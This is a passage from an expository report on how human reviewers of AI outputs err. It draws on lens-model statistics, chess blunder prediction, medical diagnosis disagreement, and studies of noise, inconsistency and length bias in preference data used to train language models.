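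The researcher fits two regressions on the same cues, one to predict the reviewer's scores and one to predict the gold labels. In 1964 Ledyard Tucker gave the equation that connects them:

r<sub>a</sub> = G × R<sub>e</sub> × R<sub>s</sub> + C × √(1 − R<sub>e</sub>²) × √(1 − R<sub>s</sub>²)

- r<sub>a</sub> is the reviewer's accuracy, measured as the correlation between their scores and the gold labels.
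- R<sub>e</sub> is how well the cues predict the gold labels, which limits what anyone can achieve by weighing those cues.
- R<sub>s</sub> is how well the cues predict the reviewer's own scores. It is low when the reviewer weighs the cues inconsistently.
- G is the correlation between the two regressions' predictions. It is low when the reviewer relies on the wrong cues.
- C is the correlation between what the two regressions leave unexplained. It is above zero if the reviewer picks up something real that the list of cues omits.

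Suppose R<sub>e</sub> is 0.8 and C is zero, and compare two reviewers:

| | G | R<sub>s</sub> | Accuracy now | Accuracy if perfectly consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, swayed by length and tone | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Ben, uses good cues erratically | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.72 |

Ana and Ben are equally accurate, but they need different remedies. Ana's errors are mostly systematic, so pooling her scores with those of people who share her habits won't help. She needs to learn which cues matter. Natalia Karelaia and Robin Hogarth (2008) reviewed lens-model studies of 249 tasks and found that the most effective feedback was information about the task itself, such as how the cues relate to the right answer. Ben's errors are mostly random, so he could judge each item several times, or the developers could replace him with the regression they fitted to his scores. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg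 found that formulas fitted to clinical psychologists' diagnoses were usually slightly more accurate than the psychologists.

The lens model can also predict errors on single items. A researcher with both regressions can apply them to a new answer and flag it if their predictions differ. For Ana, the flagged answers will be long, confident ones with faulty citations. The regression for the reviewer needs no gold labels, so developers can fit it to all of a reviewer's past judgments and save the gold labels for the other regression.

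A consistent reviewer can also have a low R<sub>s</sub>, either from using a cue that nobody recorded or from responding to a combination of features that a weighted sum can't capture, as chess players respond to chunks. To check for consistency, the researcher can repeat some items without telling the reviewer and see whether the scores match.

### How well people judge their own skill

Reviewers may misjudge their own skill, so developers have reason to be cautious about relying on reviewers' ratings of themselves. The best-known evidence is a 1999 paper by Justin Kruger and David Dunning, who tested people on humor, logic and grammar. Those in the bottom quarter scored around the 12th percentile on average but put themselves around the 62nd. Kruger and Dunning argued that people who lack a skill also lack what they need to notice that they are unskilled.

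Critics replied that much of this pattern would appear even if that explanation were false. If everyone, whatever their skill, guessed that they were at the 60th percentile, the bottom quarter, whose true average is about the 12th percentile, would overestimate themselves by about 48 points. The top quarter would underestimate themselves by about 28. Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski (2020) used methods meant to avoid this problem and found little sign of the effect in self-assessed intelligence. But Rachel Jansen and colleagues (2021) ran larger studies of grammar and logic and found that weaker performers were worse at telling which of their answers were right. Self-ratings are a weak basis for choosing reviewers under either explanation, because even the statistical one requires people's estimates to track their skill poorly.

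People who overrate themselves in general may still be right more often when they feel sure of a particular judgment, so it can be worth recording their confidence in each one.

### Experts judging AI work

Recent studies of experts who judge AI outputs fit the idea that the task matters as much as the person. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *FindTheFlaws*, assembled sound and flawed solutions to difficult problems and measured how well experts could tell them apart. An earlier version, *FindTheFlaws* (2025), reports how often the experts caught flawed items and how often they accepted good ones:

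| What the experts judged | Flawed items caught | Good items accepted | Named the same flaw as the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python solutions | 98% | 99% | not measured |
| Arguments about Python solutions | 92% | 93% | 60% |
| Sentences on surgery (majority of three clinicians) | 90% | 92% | 85% |
| Sentences on Lojban, an invented language | 87% | 99% | 87% |
| Sentences on law | 82% | 96% | 59% |
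| Answers to hard medical exam questions (one clinician) | 44% | 92% | 34% |

In every row, the experts were more likely to approve a flawed item than to reject a good one, though in some rows the gap is tiny. The programmers had to support each verdict on a solution with test cases, and they were almost always right. The single clinician approved more than half of the flawed answers. The clinicians who annotated these questions could search the internet and spent a median of 29 minutes on each, so haste probably doesn't explain such mistakes.

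But the rows differ in difficulty. The researchers chose the medical questions so that an AI model would get 80% of them wrong. The answer key came from an American exam, while most of the clinicians had trained in Britain. The researchers dropped questions where neither of two clinicians agreed with the key, but some of the remaining "errors" may be differences in medical practice. The last column measures agreement between experts, as judged by an AI model, but two experts can name different flaws and both be right.

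Programmers did much worse when an argument reached the correct verdict on a piece of code for the wrong reasons, naming the same flaw as the reference only 26% of the time. Recchia and colleagues reviewed the failures and found that both people and AI models often missed subtle errors in such arguments. Reviewers who know the conclusion is right may have little reason to examine the steps, which is a problem if their job is to check the reasoning.

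Experts can also overlook a whole category of error. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026), ten scientists with 10 to 45 years of research experience questioned an AI system about papers they had written. They first criticized the answers freely, then reviewed them again with a checklist of 34 questions. Without the checklist, all ten noticed places where the system had misunderstood a paper. They checked numbers, equations and technical terms closely, but only one set out to check the citations, which the system often invented in part. With the checklist, eight found faulty citations according to the study's table, although its text lists only five.

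The scientists were judging summaries of their own work, so lack of subject knowledge can't be the reason. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that the scientists didn't know AI systems invent citations, and that checking references takes time. Some of the improvement may come just from reading the answers twice, since nobody did a second pass without the checklist. The system also used a small, older model, and current ones may make such mistakes less often. But the finding suggests that expertise in a subject is different from expertise in how AI goes wrong, and that a reviewer needs both.

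An earlier phase of the study allows a small comparison between experts and a non-expert. Two scientists wrote comments on 68 answers between them, and each then labelled the problems in the answers to their own questions. An AI developer labelled all 68 using the same comments. Of the 49 kinds of problem they named, 20 came from both sides, 15 only from the scientists and 14 only from the developer. In one answer, the developer noted missing detail where the scientist saw that the system had put a series of tests in the wrong order. Because the developer had the scientists' comments, we can't tell how many errors a non-expert would have caught alone.

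Research proposals are harder still to judge because there is no answer key. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), ten AI safety researchers scored AI-written proposals. Four researchers independently scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then discussed their scores in pairs and revised them. Before discussion, when one researcher's scores ranked one proposal above another, researchers from the other pair agreed only 53% of the time, little better than chance.

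Discussion alone didn't help. Agreement rose clearly above chance, to 68%, only for judgments that researchers had both discussed and marked as "strong" confidence, which were fewer than a fifth of the total. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs where a strongly confident researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart, and limited how often any one proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that other experts match the reference labels on 77% of these, or 83% counting only the 50 pairs that another researcher had scored in full.

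The 77% therefore describes the clearest cases, and experts would agree less on a typical pair of proposals. It also measures agreement rather than accuracy, since nobody carried out the projects to see which were worth doing. The researchers had six months to four years of experience in the field and sometimes judged proposals outside their own area, so a more senior or specialized group might agree more.

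The recorded discussions give some idea of why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in another 9% one of them didn't know about relevant earlier work. A colleague can correct errors like these in a few minutes. But 23% came from different expectations, such as how well a technique would generalize, and 21% from different views about how to weigh importance, novelty and feasibility. An error model trained on the reference labels would count the minority view in all of these cases as a mistake.

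## Predicting errors from skill, difficulty and time in chess and medicine

Mistakes in chess endgames can be identified with certainty, unlike mistakes in research proposals. Computers have solved every position with six or fewer pieces by working backward from final positions, where the result is known, so anyone can look up whether a move was a mistake. Players have also reached these positions millions of times in recorded games, which include their ratings and often their clock times. An error model that fails with data this complete is unlikely to work where mistakes are harder to identify.

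### Counting the ways to go wrong

In *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) judged players' moves against solved chess endgames. They used 24.6 million decisions from fast online games between amateurs and another 880,000 from tournament games between the world's strongest players. They counted a move as a blunder only if it worsened the result under perfect play, for example by turning a win into a draw. They excluded positions where a blunder was impossible, either because the position was already lost or because every move was safe.

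Their main measure of difficulty is the share of legal moves that are blunders. If a player has *n* legal moves and *b* of them are blunders, then β = b/n, which is also the chance that someone moving at random would blunder. Real players do much better than that. Imagine a player who is *c* times as likely to choose any particular sound move as any particular blunder. Give each blunder a weight of 1 and each sound move a weight of *c*. The blunders then weigh *b* in total and all the moves together weigh c(n − b) + b, so

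P(error) = b / [c(n − b) + b] = β / [c − (c − 1)β]

This simple model fits the data fairly well, with *c* at about 15 for the amateurs and about 100 for the tournament players. For an amateur:

- if half the moves are blunders: 0.5 / (15 − 14 × 0.5) = 0.5 / 8 = 6%
- if nine in ten are blunders: 0.9 / (15 − 14 × 0.9) = 0.9 / 2.4 = 38%

By this formula, a tournament player errs about 1% of the time in the easier position and about 8% of the time in the harder one, which is more often than the amateur errs in the easier one.

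The actual games show the same thing. Players rated 2700, among the best in the world, blundered more often when nine moves in ten were wrong than players rated 1200 did when three in ten were. Among the amateurs, raising β by 0.2 increased the error rate more than a drop of 600 rating points did. A 600-point gap is large, since a player rated only 400 points higher than an opponent already scores about 91% of the available points against them. Greater skill cut the error rate by roughly the same proportion at every level of difficulty.

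In games where each player had three minutes, the error rate stayed nearly flat until players had about ten seconds left on their clock, then rose sharply. Players also blundered more often on moves they had spent longer on, even when Anderson and colleagues compared players facing the same position. Players seem to take longer when they don't know what to do.

Review tools could easily record how long each verdict takes. But reviewers can also make mistakes by skimming, so a developer would have to check, for each kind of work, whether slow or fast verdicts are more likely to be wrong.

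### Difficulty against skill

To compare the three kinds of information, Anderson and colleagues built a set of 600,000 amateur decisions and trained a model to identify the blunders. Half the decisions were blunders, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Information given to the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Time left on the clock | 53% |
| Ratings of both players | 55% |
| Share of moves that are blunders (β) | 73% |
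| All measures of difficulty | 75% |
| Difficulty, ratings and time together | 75% |

The extra measures of difficulty are based on how many ways the opponent could go wrong in reply. A blunder that is hard to punish is probably also hard to recognize as a blunder. Among positions with the same *n* and *b*, these measures alone predicted errors with about 70% accuracy on average, so difficulty depends on more than the number of bad moves.

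Ratings look almost useless in the table partly because the positions vary so much in difficulty. In a separate test, Anderson and colleagues took 25 positions that had each produced over 500 blunders and predicted errors within each one. Predictions from ratings alone were right 62% of the time, and adding time raised this to 63%.

Which figure matters depends on the decision. A developer needs to know which code changes are difficult when choosing which ones get a second review, and which reviewers are skilled when choosing who should review a particular change. In the sentence-pair labels that Chew and colleagues studied, the odds of an error varied more between items than between annotators, which gives some reason to expect a similar pattern outside chess.

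People are not especially good at making these predictions. In an online quiz, 720 participants saw pairs of endgame positions and chose the one in which the player had blundered. They were right 69% of the time, compared with 79% for the model. The comparison somewhat favored the model, because it had the number of blunders from the solved endgames, while the participants had to work out the position for themselves.

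### When stronger players err more

In most of the common positions that Anderson and colleagues show, the error rate falls as ratings rise, but in some it stays flat and in several it goes up. The increases can't be explained by stronger players' occasional willingness to accept a small loss as part of a deeper plan. The player had a forced win and could do no worse than draw, so giving up the win could gain nothing.

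The paper doesn't determine the cause. The stronger players may have been following a rule that usually works and that weaker players hadn't learned, which would make these "strong but wrong" errors in James Reason's sense. Similarly, in code review, a senior engineer might approve a change because they remember how a software library behaves, while a newcomer looks it up and finds that the latest version behaves differently.

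An error model that assumes more skill always means fewer errors will make wrong predictions for items on which more skilled people make more errors. A developer who sends every difficult item to the most senior reviewer will assign these items to someone more likely to get them wrong. We don't know how common such items are, because the paper gives only a small set of examples, all from chess positions that come up unusually often.

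### The measure needs the right answer

To calculate β, someone must already know which moves are blunders. A computer can look that up in an endgame with six pieces, but a supervisor who already knew which of a reviewer's verdicts on an AI's work were wrong would not need to predict them. The 75% figure is therefore good evidence about why people err, but nobody can use the same method to oversee work whose quality is unknown.

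Counting the wrong options would not help much with most AI review. A reviewer accepting or rejecting an output and an annotator choosing the better of two answers each have two options, one of them wrong. β is therefore 0.5 for every item, and the formula gives every item the same chance of error. Difficulty must depend on something else, such as how hard the output's flaw is to notice. Statistical models can estimate an item's difficulty without gold labels, but only after several reviewers have answered it.

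### Learning to recognize a difficult position

A predictor used without the correct answers has to learn what difficult items look like. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, trained a neural network to do this for entire chess games. The complete game has no perfect answer key, so they used Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any person. They converted its evaluations into chances of winning and counted a move as a blunder if it lowered the player's chance by at least 10 percentage points.

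The network learned from 182 million blunders and 272 million other moves. In a test with equal numbers of each, it was right 67.7% of the time from the board alone. Adding the players' ratings, the time on their clocks and Stockfish's score for the position raised its accuracy to 71.7%. The lower figure is the better guide to what a supervisor could do, because a supervisor would rarely have anything like Stockfish's score.

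They also tried to predict whether more than 10% of players had blundered in a given position. For positions that had come up more than ten times, the best network was right 76.9% of the time. This was easier than predicting one player's next move, perhaps because individual lapses tend to average out across a group. The positions were also more familiar, since almost all came from openings and endgames. For AI review, a similar model might predict which items many reviewers will get wrong more reliably than which reviewer will make a mistake on a given day. But a majority vote would easily correct an error that only 10% of reviewers make independently, so a developer would want to set the threshold much higher.

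This approach doesn't need the answer in advance, but training it takes a very large number of them. Shi and colleagues, who studied committees judging AI work, had gold labels for 3,957 items, not hundreds of millions. A network that has learned what a difficult output looks like may also need new gold labels whenever the developer replaces the system under review.

### What a balanced test hides

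An accuracy of 71.7% is less useful than it sounds, because half the moves in the test were blunders, whereas most moves in real games are fine. The numbers Anderson and colleagues give for common endgames imply that about 4.5% of the amateurs' moves were blunders.

Suppose 5% of moves are errors and the network is right 71.7% of the time on errors and on sound moves alike. Among 10,000 moves:

- it flags 359 of the 500 errors;
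- it also flags 2,689 of the 9,500 sound moves;
- so 359 of the 3,048 flagged moves, or about 12%, are errors.

The same accuracy gives very different results at other error rates:

| Share of all moves that are errors | Share of moves flagged | Share of flagged moves that are errors | Share of unflagged moves that are errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 29% | 2.5% | 0.4% |
| 5% | 30% | 12% | 2% |
| 20% | 37% | 39% | 9% |
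| 50% | 50% | 72% | 28% |

The flags could still help a developer choose what to review again. At an error rate of 5%, a second review of the flagged 30% of moves would reach 72% of the errors, while reviewing a random 30% would reach only 30% of them. But the developer could not reverse every flagged verdict, because about seven in eight would have been right. Flagging fewer moves might raise the share of errors among them, but we can't tell from the published accuracy how many errors that would miss.

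On some kinds of work, people reviewing AI output make errors well over 5% of the time. In *FindTheFlaws*, a single clinician accepted more than half of the flawed answers to hard medical questions. A moderately accurate model of reviewer error would be more useful for such work than for routine approvals.

### Predicting the move itself

A model can predict which move a player will make instead of whether the player will err. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained networks called Maia mainly for this task, using games by players of different strengths.

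A weakened chess program doesn't play like a weak human player. Versions of Stockfish that looked only a few moves ahead matched people's moves 33% to 41% of the time, and the strongest versions were generally the best predictors, even of fairly weak players. The Maia networks matched 46% to 53% of moves, and each was most accurate for players rated close to those whose games it had trained on. If this holds outside chess, a developer can't realistically model a careless reviewer just by using a smaller AI.

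Move prediction has improved since. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that Maia-3 matches 57.1% of human moves, compared with 52.0% for Maia-2 and 55.9% for the best earlier system. Part of the improvement in recent models comes from using information about earlier moves in the game. *Otter* (Kumar S, 2026) found that adding the last 20 moves raised accuracy by 5.2 percentage points, and adding clock information raised it by another 2.4.

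But a model can get better at predicting moves without getting better at predicting errors. If 70% of players find the sound move in a position, 20% make one blunder and 10% make another, the most likely move is the sound one. A model that always predicts the most likely move will miss every error in that position, even if it estimates the percentages exactly. Kumar S reports that Otter systematically underpredicts blunders for this reason and says that all earlier models of human chess share the problem.

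Adding up the model's probabilities for the two blunders would give the right warning, a 30% chance of error, but we would have to know which moves are blunders, which is the same problem as before. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg used their move predictors to forecast blunders, a network they had trained specifically for that task did far better.

Models of individual players now need far less data. Earlier ones needed about 5,000 games from the player, or roughly 1,000 hours of play. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) needed only 20 games, or about 800 usable positions, in *Learning to Imitate with Less*. They found well-documented players with a similar style, then adjusted the model to the new player. Accuracy rose from 51.4% to 53.2%, a modest gain, though people are too inconsistent for any model to get close to 100%. An annotator may well produce 800 judgments within weeks, so a personal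 model is feasible, but the chess results give little reason to expect it to do much better than a good general model of reviewers.

### Copying errors without sharing their cause

A model can also make a novice's mistakes for reasons a novice wouldn't have. Maia-2 is a single network that takes a player's rating as an input and imitates players of that strength. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) collected more than a million positions where Maia-2 blunders at low rating settings and finds the best move at high ones. They then trained simple classifiers to read 172 facts about the board, such as whether a piece is under threat, from the network's internal activity.

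The classifiers were right about 96% of the time at every rating setting. When Jiao and colleagues retrained only the final layer, which turns the internal activity into a move, the network's share of best moves at the lowest settings rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. So the information about the threat is still there when the network plays as a novice, but it has less influence on the move. A real novice might never have noticed the threat at all. (The 172 facts all concern the current board, so the network could still lose information about longer plans.)

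This may not matter for prediction alone, because a model that reproduces reviewers' errors can show a developer where to look, however it works internally. It is much weaker evidence about how to prevent those errors. Reviewers who overlook a flaw need different help from reviewers who notice it and wrongly decide it's harmless, and we can't tell which kind they are from a model that makes the same mistakes.

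### Predicting where doctors will disagree

Medicine is closer to AI review than chess is, because the right answer is often uncertain and expensive to obtain. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2018), in *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions*, studied photographs of the back of the eye, which doctors grade from 1 to 5 for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness. Patients at grade 3 or above need to see a specialist. For more than 20% of the images, doctors disagreed about whether the patient needed a specialist.

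Raghu and colleagues measured disagreement as the chance that two of an image's grades, drawn at random with replacement, would differ. If two doctors give an image a 1 and another gives it a 3, the score is 1 − (2/3)² − (1/3)² = 0.44. They then trained a model to predict from the image alone whether disagreement would be high.

A more obvious method is to train a model to predict the grade and treat an undecided prediction as a warning. This can fail when doctors have information that the model lacks. For example, one kind of image might look ambiguous, but the patient's history might always show the grade, which is 1 for half the patients and 3 for the rest, so the doctors would always agree. A model with only the image would give each grade a 50% chance and flag every case, while a model trained directly on disagreement would learn that doctors agree on these images.

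The direct method scored slightly higher, at 78.1% compared with 76.6% for the best version of the other method. The score is the chance that the model ranks a disputed image above an undisputed one, so guessing would give 50%.

Disagreement is not the same as error, so Raghu and colleagues also tested the model on a smaller set with better labels. Typically more than ten specialists had graded each image separately, and three doctors had then discussed it and agreed on one grade. The model scored 81% at picking out images where the majority grade differed from the agreed one, and 86% at picking out those where the two grades conflicted over whether the patient needed a specialist.

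The model did equally well, at about 85%, in the more worrying case where most doctors had seen no disease but the discussion found some. A majority vote would not catch these mistakes. The model learned to find them from disagreement between doctors alone, without training on any of the settled grades, and its training images were a different set with noisier grades.

Another test compared the model with groups of doctors at ranking images by how far individual grades differed from the settled grade. The model did about as well as a ranking based on five doctors' grades, even though only that ranking used the settled grade.

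Developers could copy this method fairly easily. They could have several reviewers judge a sample of outputs, train a model to predict where reviewers disagree, and send the remaining items it flags to a second reviewer. They would need gold labels only to check the results. The method should work better for checking code or medical facts than for comparing essays. Most disagreements in the preference data that *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* examined were not pure errors, so most flags on similar data would probably mark ambiguous questions or differences of taste.

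The method also can't find a mistake that every reviewer makes. The test might not reveal such a mistake either, because the settled grades came from doctors talking to each other.

### Missed heart attacks

Patient outcomes can reveal mistakes that doctors share. In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) used outcomes to study how emergency doctors decide whom to test for a blocked coronary artery. A missed blockage can kill, but the definitive test is invasive and carries risks.

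Researchers had records of 246,265 visits to one large hospital and trained a model to predict, from what was on file at the start of a visit, whether a test would lead to treatment for a blockage. They then used the model on patients it hadn't trained on to find groups where the doctors might be making mistakes.

Unnecessary tests were easy to find because the results were on record. About 1% of tests found a blockage in the tenth of tested patients with the lowest predicted risk, compared with 55% in the tenth with the highest. Mullainathan and Obermeyer estimate that 62% of the tests cost more than $150,000 for each year of life they saved.

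Tests that doctors should have ordered but didn't are much harder to identify. Even in the group with the highest predicted risk, only 38% of patients got a test, and nobody knows what a test would have shown in the rest. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. The gold label exists only for patients the doctor chose to test, so its availability depends on the decision being studied.

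Filling in the missing test results with the model's predictions would imply 2,738 blockages among the high-risk patients who went untested, when doctors found only 266 among those they did test. Mullainathan and Obermeyer consider that implausible. The doctors could examine the patient and look at the heart tracing, but the model had neither source of information. When the researchers added the tracing for patients who had one, the predicted risk fell for every one of the highest-risk untested patients, so at least some of the doctors' apparent errors were mistakes by the model.

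Over the next 30 days, about 1.1% of untested patients died or had another serious heart problem on record. In the small group with the highest predicted risk, 15.6% did, well above the 2% risk at which clinical guidelines recommend considering a test.

Two facts count against the explanation that doctors recognized the danger but thought the untested high-risk patients too frail for treatment. These patients were 58.5 years old on average, about the same as those who got tests. Many had not even had an electrocardiogram, which is cheap and harmless and which doctors order at the slightest suspicion of heart trouble.

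The best evidence comes from differences between shifts. Some teams order more tests than others, and patients don't choose which team is on duty when they arrive. High-risk patients who arrived during the shifts that tested most were 2.5 percentage points less likely to die within a year, a reduction of about a third. Across all patients, extra testing had no clear benefit. The doctors' mistakes therefore seem to be mostly about whom to test, and telling them to test more or less overall would reduce one kind of error and increase the other.

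Mullainathan and Obermeyer also found a pattern in the doctors' mistakes. A fairly simple model best predicted whom the doctors would test, while the best predictor of actual blockages was more complex. The doctors gave too much weight to conspicuous symptoms such as chest pain. In terms of the lens model, their G was too low, and comparing the two models can show in advance which patients doctors are likely to misjudge.

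### Finding out about rejected work

The selective labels problem is even worse for people who review AI outputs. An untested patient may come back with a heart attack, but a rejected code change usually leaves no such evidence of a mistake.

An error model trained only on approved work can also learn false patterns. Suppose reviewers reject messy-looking code unless they have checked it with special care. The messy changes they approve will then be unusually good, and a model trained on faults found after approval will associate messiness with safety. If the developer then used the model to decide which reviews to waive, the kind of code that reviewers used to reject would be accepted without review.

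The simplest remedy is to choose some items at random and check them thoroughly, whatever the reviewer decided. For code, this might mean running the rejected changes in an isolated test environment. Thorough checks take a lot of work, but a random sample gives unbiased estimates of the error rates for both approvals and rejections.

A cheaper option borrows the idea of comparing shifts. A developer can assign changes to reviewers at random and compare a strict reviewer with a lenient one:

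| | Approved, per 100 changes | Faulty among those approved |
|---|---|---|
| Strict reviewer | 60 | 3 |
| Lenient reviewer | 80 | 8 |

If the lenient reviewer approves everything the strict one would, the extra 20 approvals contain 5 faults. The strict reviewer is rejecting 15 sound changes to stop 5 faulty ones, and whether this is worth it depends on how much damage a fault does. In practice, each reviewer will approve some changes that the other rejects, which makes the estimate less reliable. Some of the 20 changes that both would reject may also be sound, but the comparison can't show how many.

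## Errors in the human preferences used to train language models

Chess endgames have an answer key, and a missed heart attack may eventually turn up in a patient's records. Preference data seldom offer either kind of evidence, so researchers have measured several other things, which people sometimes quote as if they were all error rates:

- Disagreement is how often two people judge the same item differently.
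- Inconsistency is how often one person judges the same item differently on two occasions, or gives different judgments of two items that mean the same thing.
- Estimated noise is the share of labels that an algorithm flags as suspicious.
- Error is how often a judgment differs from a gold label.

If every annotator always prefers the longer of two answers, their labels will be wrong whenever the shorter answer is better. But the annotators will never disagree with each other or contradict themselves, and an algorithm trained on their labels will flag almost none of them as suspicious.

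### From disagreement to error

HH-RLHF is a set of about 160,000 comparisons that Anthropic released in 2022. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) reports that researchers and annotators agreed on about 63% of the original comparisons. When Wu asked 50 new people to judge a selection of the comparisons, they agreed with the existing labels 56% of the time.

If two people disagree on 37% of pairs, about 25% of their labels are wrong, assuming that every pair has a right answer and that the two are equally accurate and make unrelated mistakes. Under these assumptions, if each person is right a share *a* of the time, they agree on a² + (1 − a)² of the pairs, so 63% agreement implies that each is right about 75% of the time. If they share some of their mistakes, the true error rate is higher. If some pairs have no right answer, part of the disagreement isn't error.

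To measure error directly, researchers need answers whose quality they know independently. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked an AI model to write legal documents for 30 tasks at three levels of quality (excellent, good and intermediate). Practicing lawyers with 3 to 35 years of experience then compared documents from different levels. They preferred the one meant to be better 66.9% of the time.

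That leaves an error rate of about 33%, but the gold label is only the instruction the AI received, and a document written to an "intermediate" standard may sometimes be the better one. The researchers also chose levels that were fairly close together so the comparisons wouldn't be trivial. Lawyers may do much better when the difference in quality is large.

### How an algorithm flags a label

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, estimated the noise in five well-known datasets:

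| Dataset | Who labelled it | Share of labels flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | people and AI | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | people | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | people | 39.0% |
| SHP | people | 47.8% |

They used Cleanlab, an open-source tool based on a method that Curtis Northcutt and colleagues published in 2021. In its basic form, the method works like this:

1. Train a model to predict the labels, always testing it on examples that it didn't train on.
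2. For each label, take the examples that carry it and average the probability that the model gives to that label. This average becomes the label's threshold.
3. Flag an example if the model gives a different label a probability above that label's threshold.

If the threshold for "bad" is 60%, the tool flags an annotator's "good" label when the model's probability for "bad" is 65%.

A flag therefore means that a model would have predicted a different label, and the flag might be wrong for several reasons. One is that the labels are hard to predict. If a model has learned nothing and its probabilities scatter around 50% whatever the label, the method will flag about half of a balanced dataset, which is close to the 48% it flagged in SHP.

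The model may also lack information that the annotator had. Pan and colleagues count 321,600 examples in HH-RLHF, twice the number of pairs, so they probably had the model judge each answer alone. An annotator who picks a mediocre answer over a terrible one has made no mistake, but a model that sees only the mediocre answer may well predict the label "rejected". HelpSteer's annotators scored each answer separately, so the problem doesn't arise there. The gap between 4% and 39% may reflect the form of the labels more than the care of the annotators.

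The method also tends to miss systematic errors, because the model learns them. If annotators usually prefer confident answers, the model will learn to predict that preference and may flag the one annotator who correctly chose a cautious answer.

The harm from wrong labels depends on which pairs of responses are mislabeled, as well as how many. Wu reversed 30% of the labels in HH-RLHF and trained reward models on the result. The models still learned most of what they should when the reversed labels belonged to pairs with a clear winner, but almost nothing useful when they belonged to the closest pairs. People presumably also make the most mistakes on close pairs.

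### Scoring the same thing twice

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, measured how often people scored similar items inconsistently in two datasets. People scored a chatbot's answers in PRISM and the harmfulness of requests in PluriHarms, both out of 100. The researchers used software to find pairs of similar items scored by the same person, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by 15 points or more. By this measure, 20% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 36% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms were inconsistent.

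The PluriHarms figure is too high as a measure of inconsistency. It comes from 100 annotators but only seven pairs of requests, and in four of those pairs one request was more harmful than the other, so their scores should have differed. In the other three pairs, both requests had the same meaning, yet an annotator's two scores differed by more than 15 points 29% of the time and by more than 30 points 17% of the time. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version of the same request.

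Ghafouri and colleagues report that the median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56% of their own pairs, although the rate across all pairs was 20%. This is puzzling, but both figures can be true if a few consistent people supplied most of the pairs, or if the median leaves out everyone who was never inconsistent.

Some people in PRISM scored the same answer more than once. One person gave a chatbot's greeting in reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which a person's scores for the same answer differed by at least 15 points. They concluded that in 25 of them the person had no real opinion to report. In another 14, the person seemed to have formed an opinion on the spot and might have weighed things differently another day. Because all 44 cases had gaps this large, they can't be used to estimate how often people contradict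 themselves.

The type of content strongly predicted the type of inconsistency, but partly by definition, because the researchers had already decided that people have no real opinion when the content gives them nothing to have an opinion about.

Inconsistent annotators can change the outcome of a majority vote. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the less consistent annotators from PluriHarms, the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6% of requests. The more consistent annotators gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, but without gold labels there was no way to check whether they were right and the others too lenient. Part of the link between consistency and higher scores may also come from the scale itself, since someone who scores every request at 100 is perfectly consistent.

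Developers would probably struggle to screen out inconsistent annotators in advance, because annotators' demographics, politics and psychological traits explained little or none of the difference in their consistency. It is more practical to repeat a few items for every annotator, which reveals random errors but not systematic ones.

### Defending a choice one didn't make

Choice blindness is the failure to notice that someone has replaced your choice with another. In a 2005 experiment, people chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the researchers then handed them the other photograph without telling them. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many explained why they had preferred a face they had rejected.

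In Wu's experiment on preference labels, 50 people each compared 20 pairs of answers. After half of their choices, a new page showed the chosen answer alone and asked why it was better. On four of the 20 trials, the page instead showed the rejected answer, under a heading that identified it as the person's choice.

Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 participants never objected. One participant had chosen a reasonable explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When the page then displayed the other answer, which described Lucifer as a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

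The 91% of swaps that passed without objection overstates how often people were fooled, because Wu counted a swap as noticed only if the person wrote that this wasn't the answer they had chosen. About 40% of participants showed some sign of awareness, and nine who had never objected described the trick when Wu asked about the study afterwards. They may have kept quiet because they assumed it was a glitch or didn't want to make trouble in a paid task.

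The experiment also doesn't show that the labels were wrong, because each swap came after the choice. It does suggest that asking annotators to confirm their choices on a second page would catch few slips. An annotator who means to click the left-hand answer but clicks the right-hand one may read that answer on the next page and explain why it's better.

If people can give fluent reasons for choices they never made, their reasons for real choices may be wrong too. This weakens the case for diagnosing reviewers' errors by asking for their reasons. Corrections are probably more informative, because a reviewer who marks the faulty line has at least found it.

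### Longer answers

People often prefer longer answers. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of AI judges, people rated the longer answer as more relevant in 85.6% of Hindi comparisons. The longer answers may have been more relevant, so this result alone doesn't show that people made a mistake.

Yang and colleagues came closer to separating length from quality. In their original pairs, the longer document was also the better one 99.3% of the time. The researchers then kept the excellent documents and had the AI rewrite the weaker ones to be longer. Twelve of the lawyers returned and made 300 comparisons within the new pairs.

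On the original versions of these pairs, the lawyers had preferred the excellent document 70.3% of the time. Once the weaker document was longer, they preferred the excellent one only 43.7% of the time. Yang and colleagues split the effect in two with a simple model, in which Q is the advantage from quality and L the advantage from length:

- excellent document longer: 50% + Q + L = 70.3%
- excellent document shorter: 50% + Q − L = 43.7%

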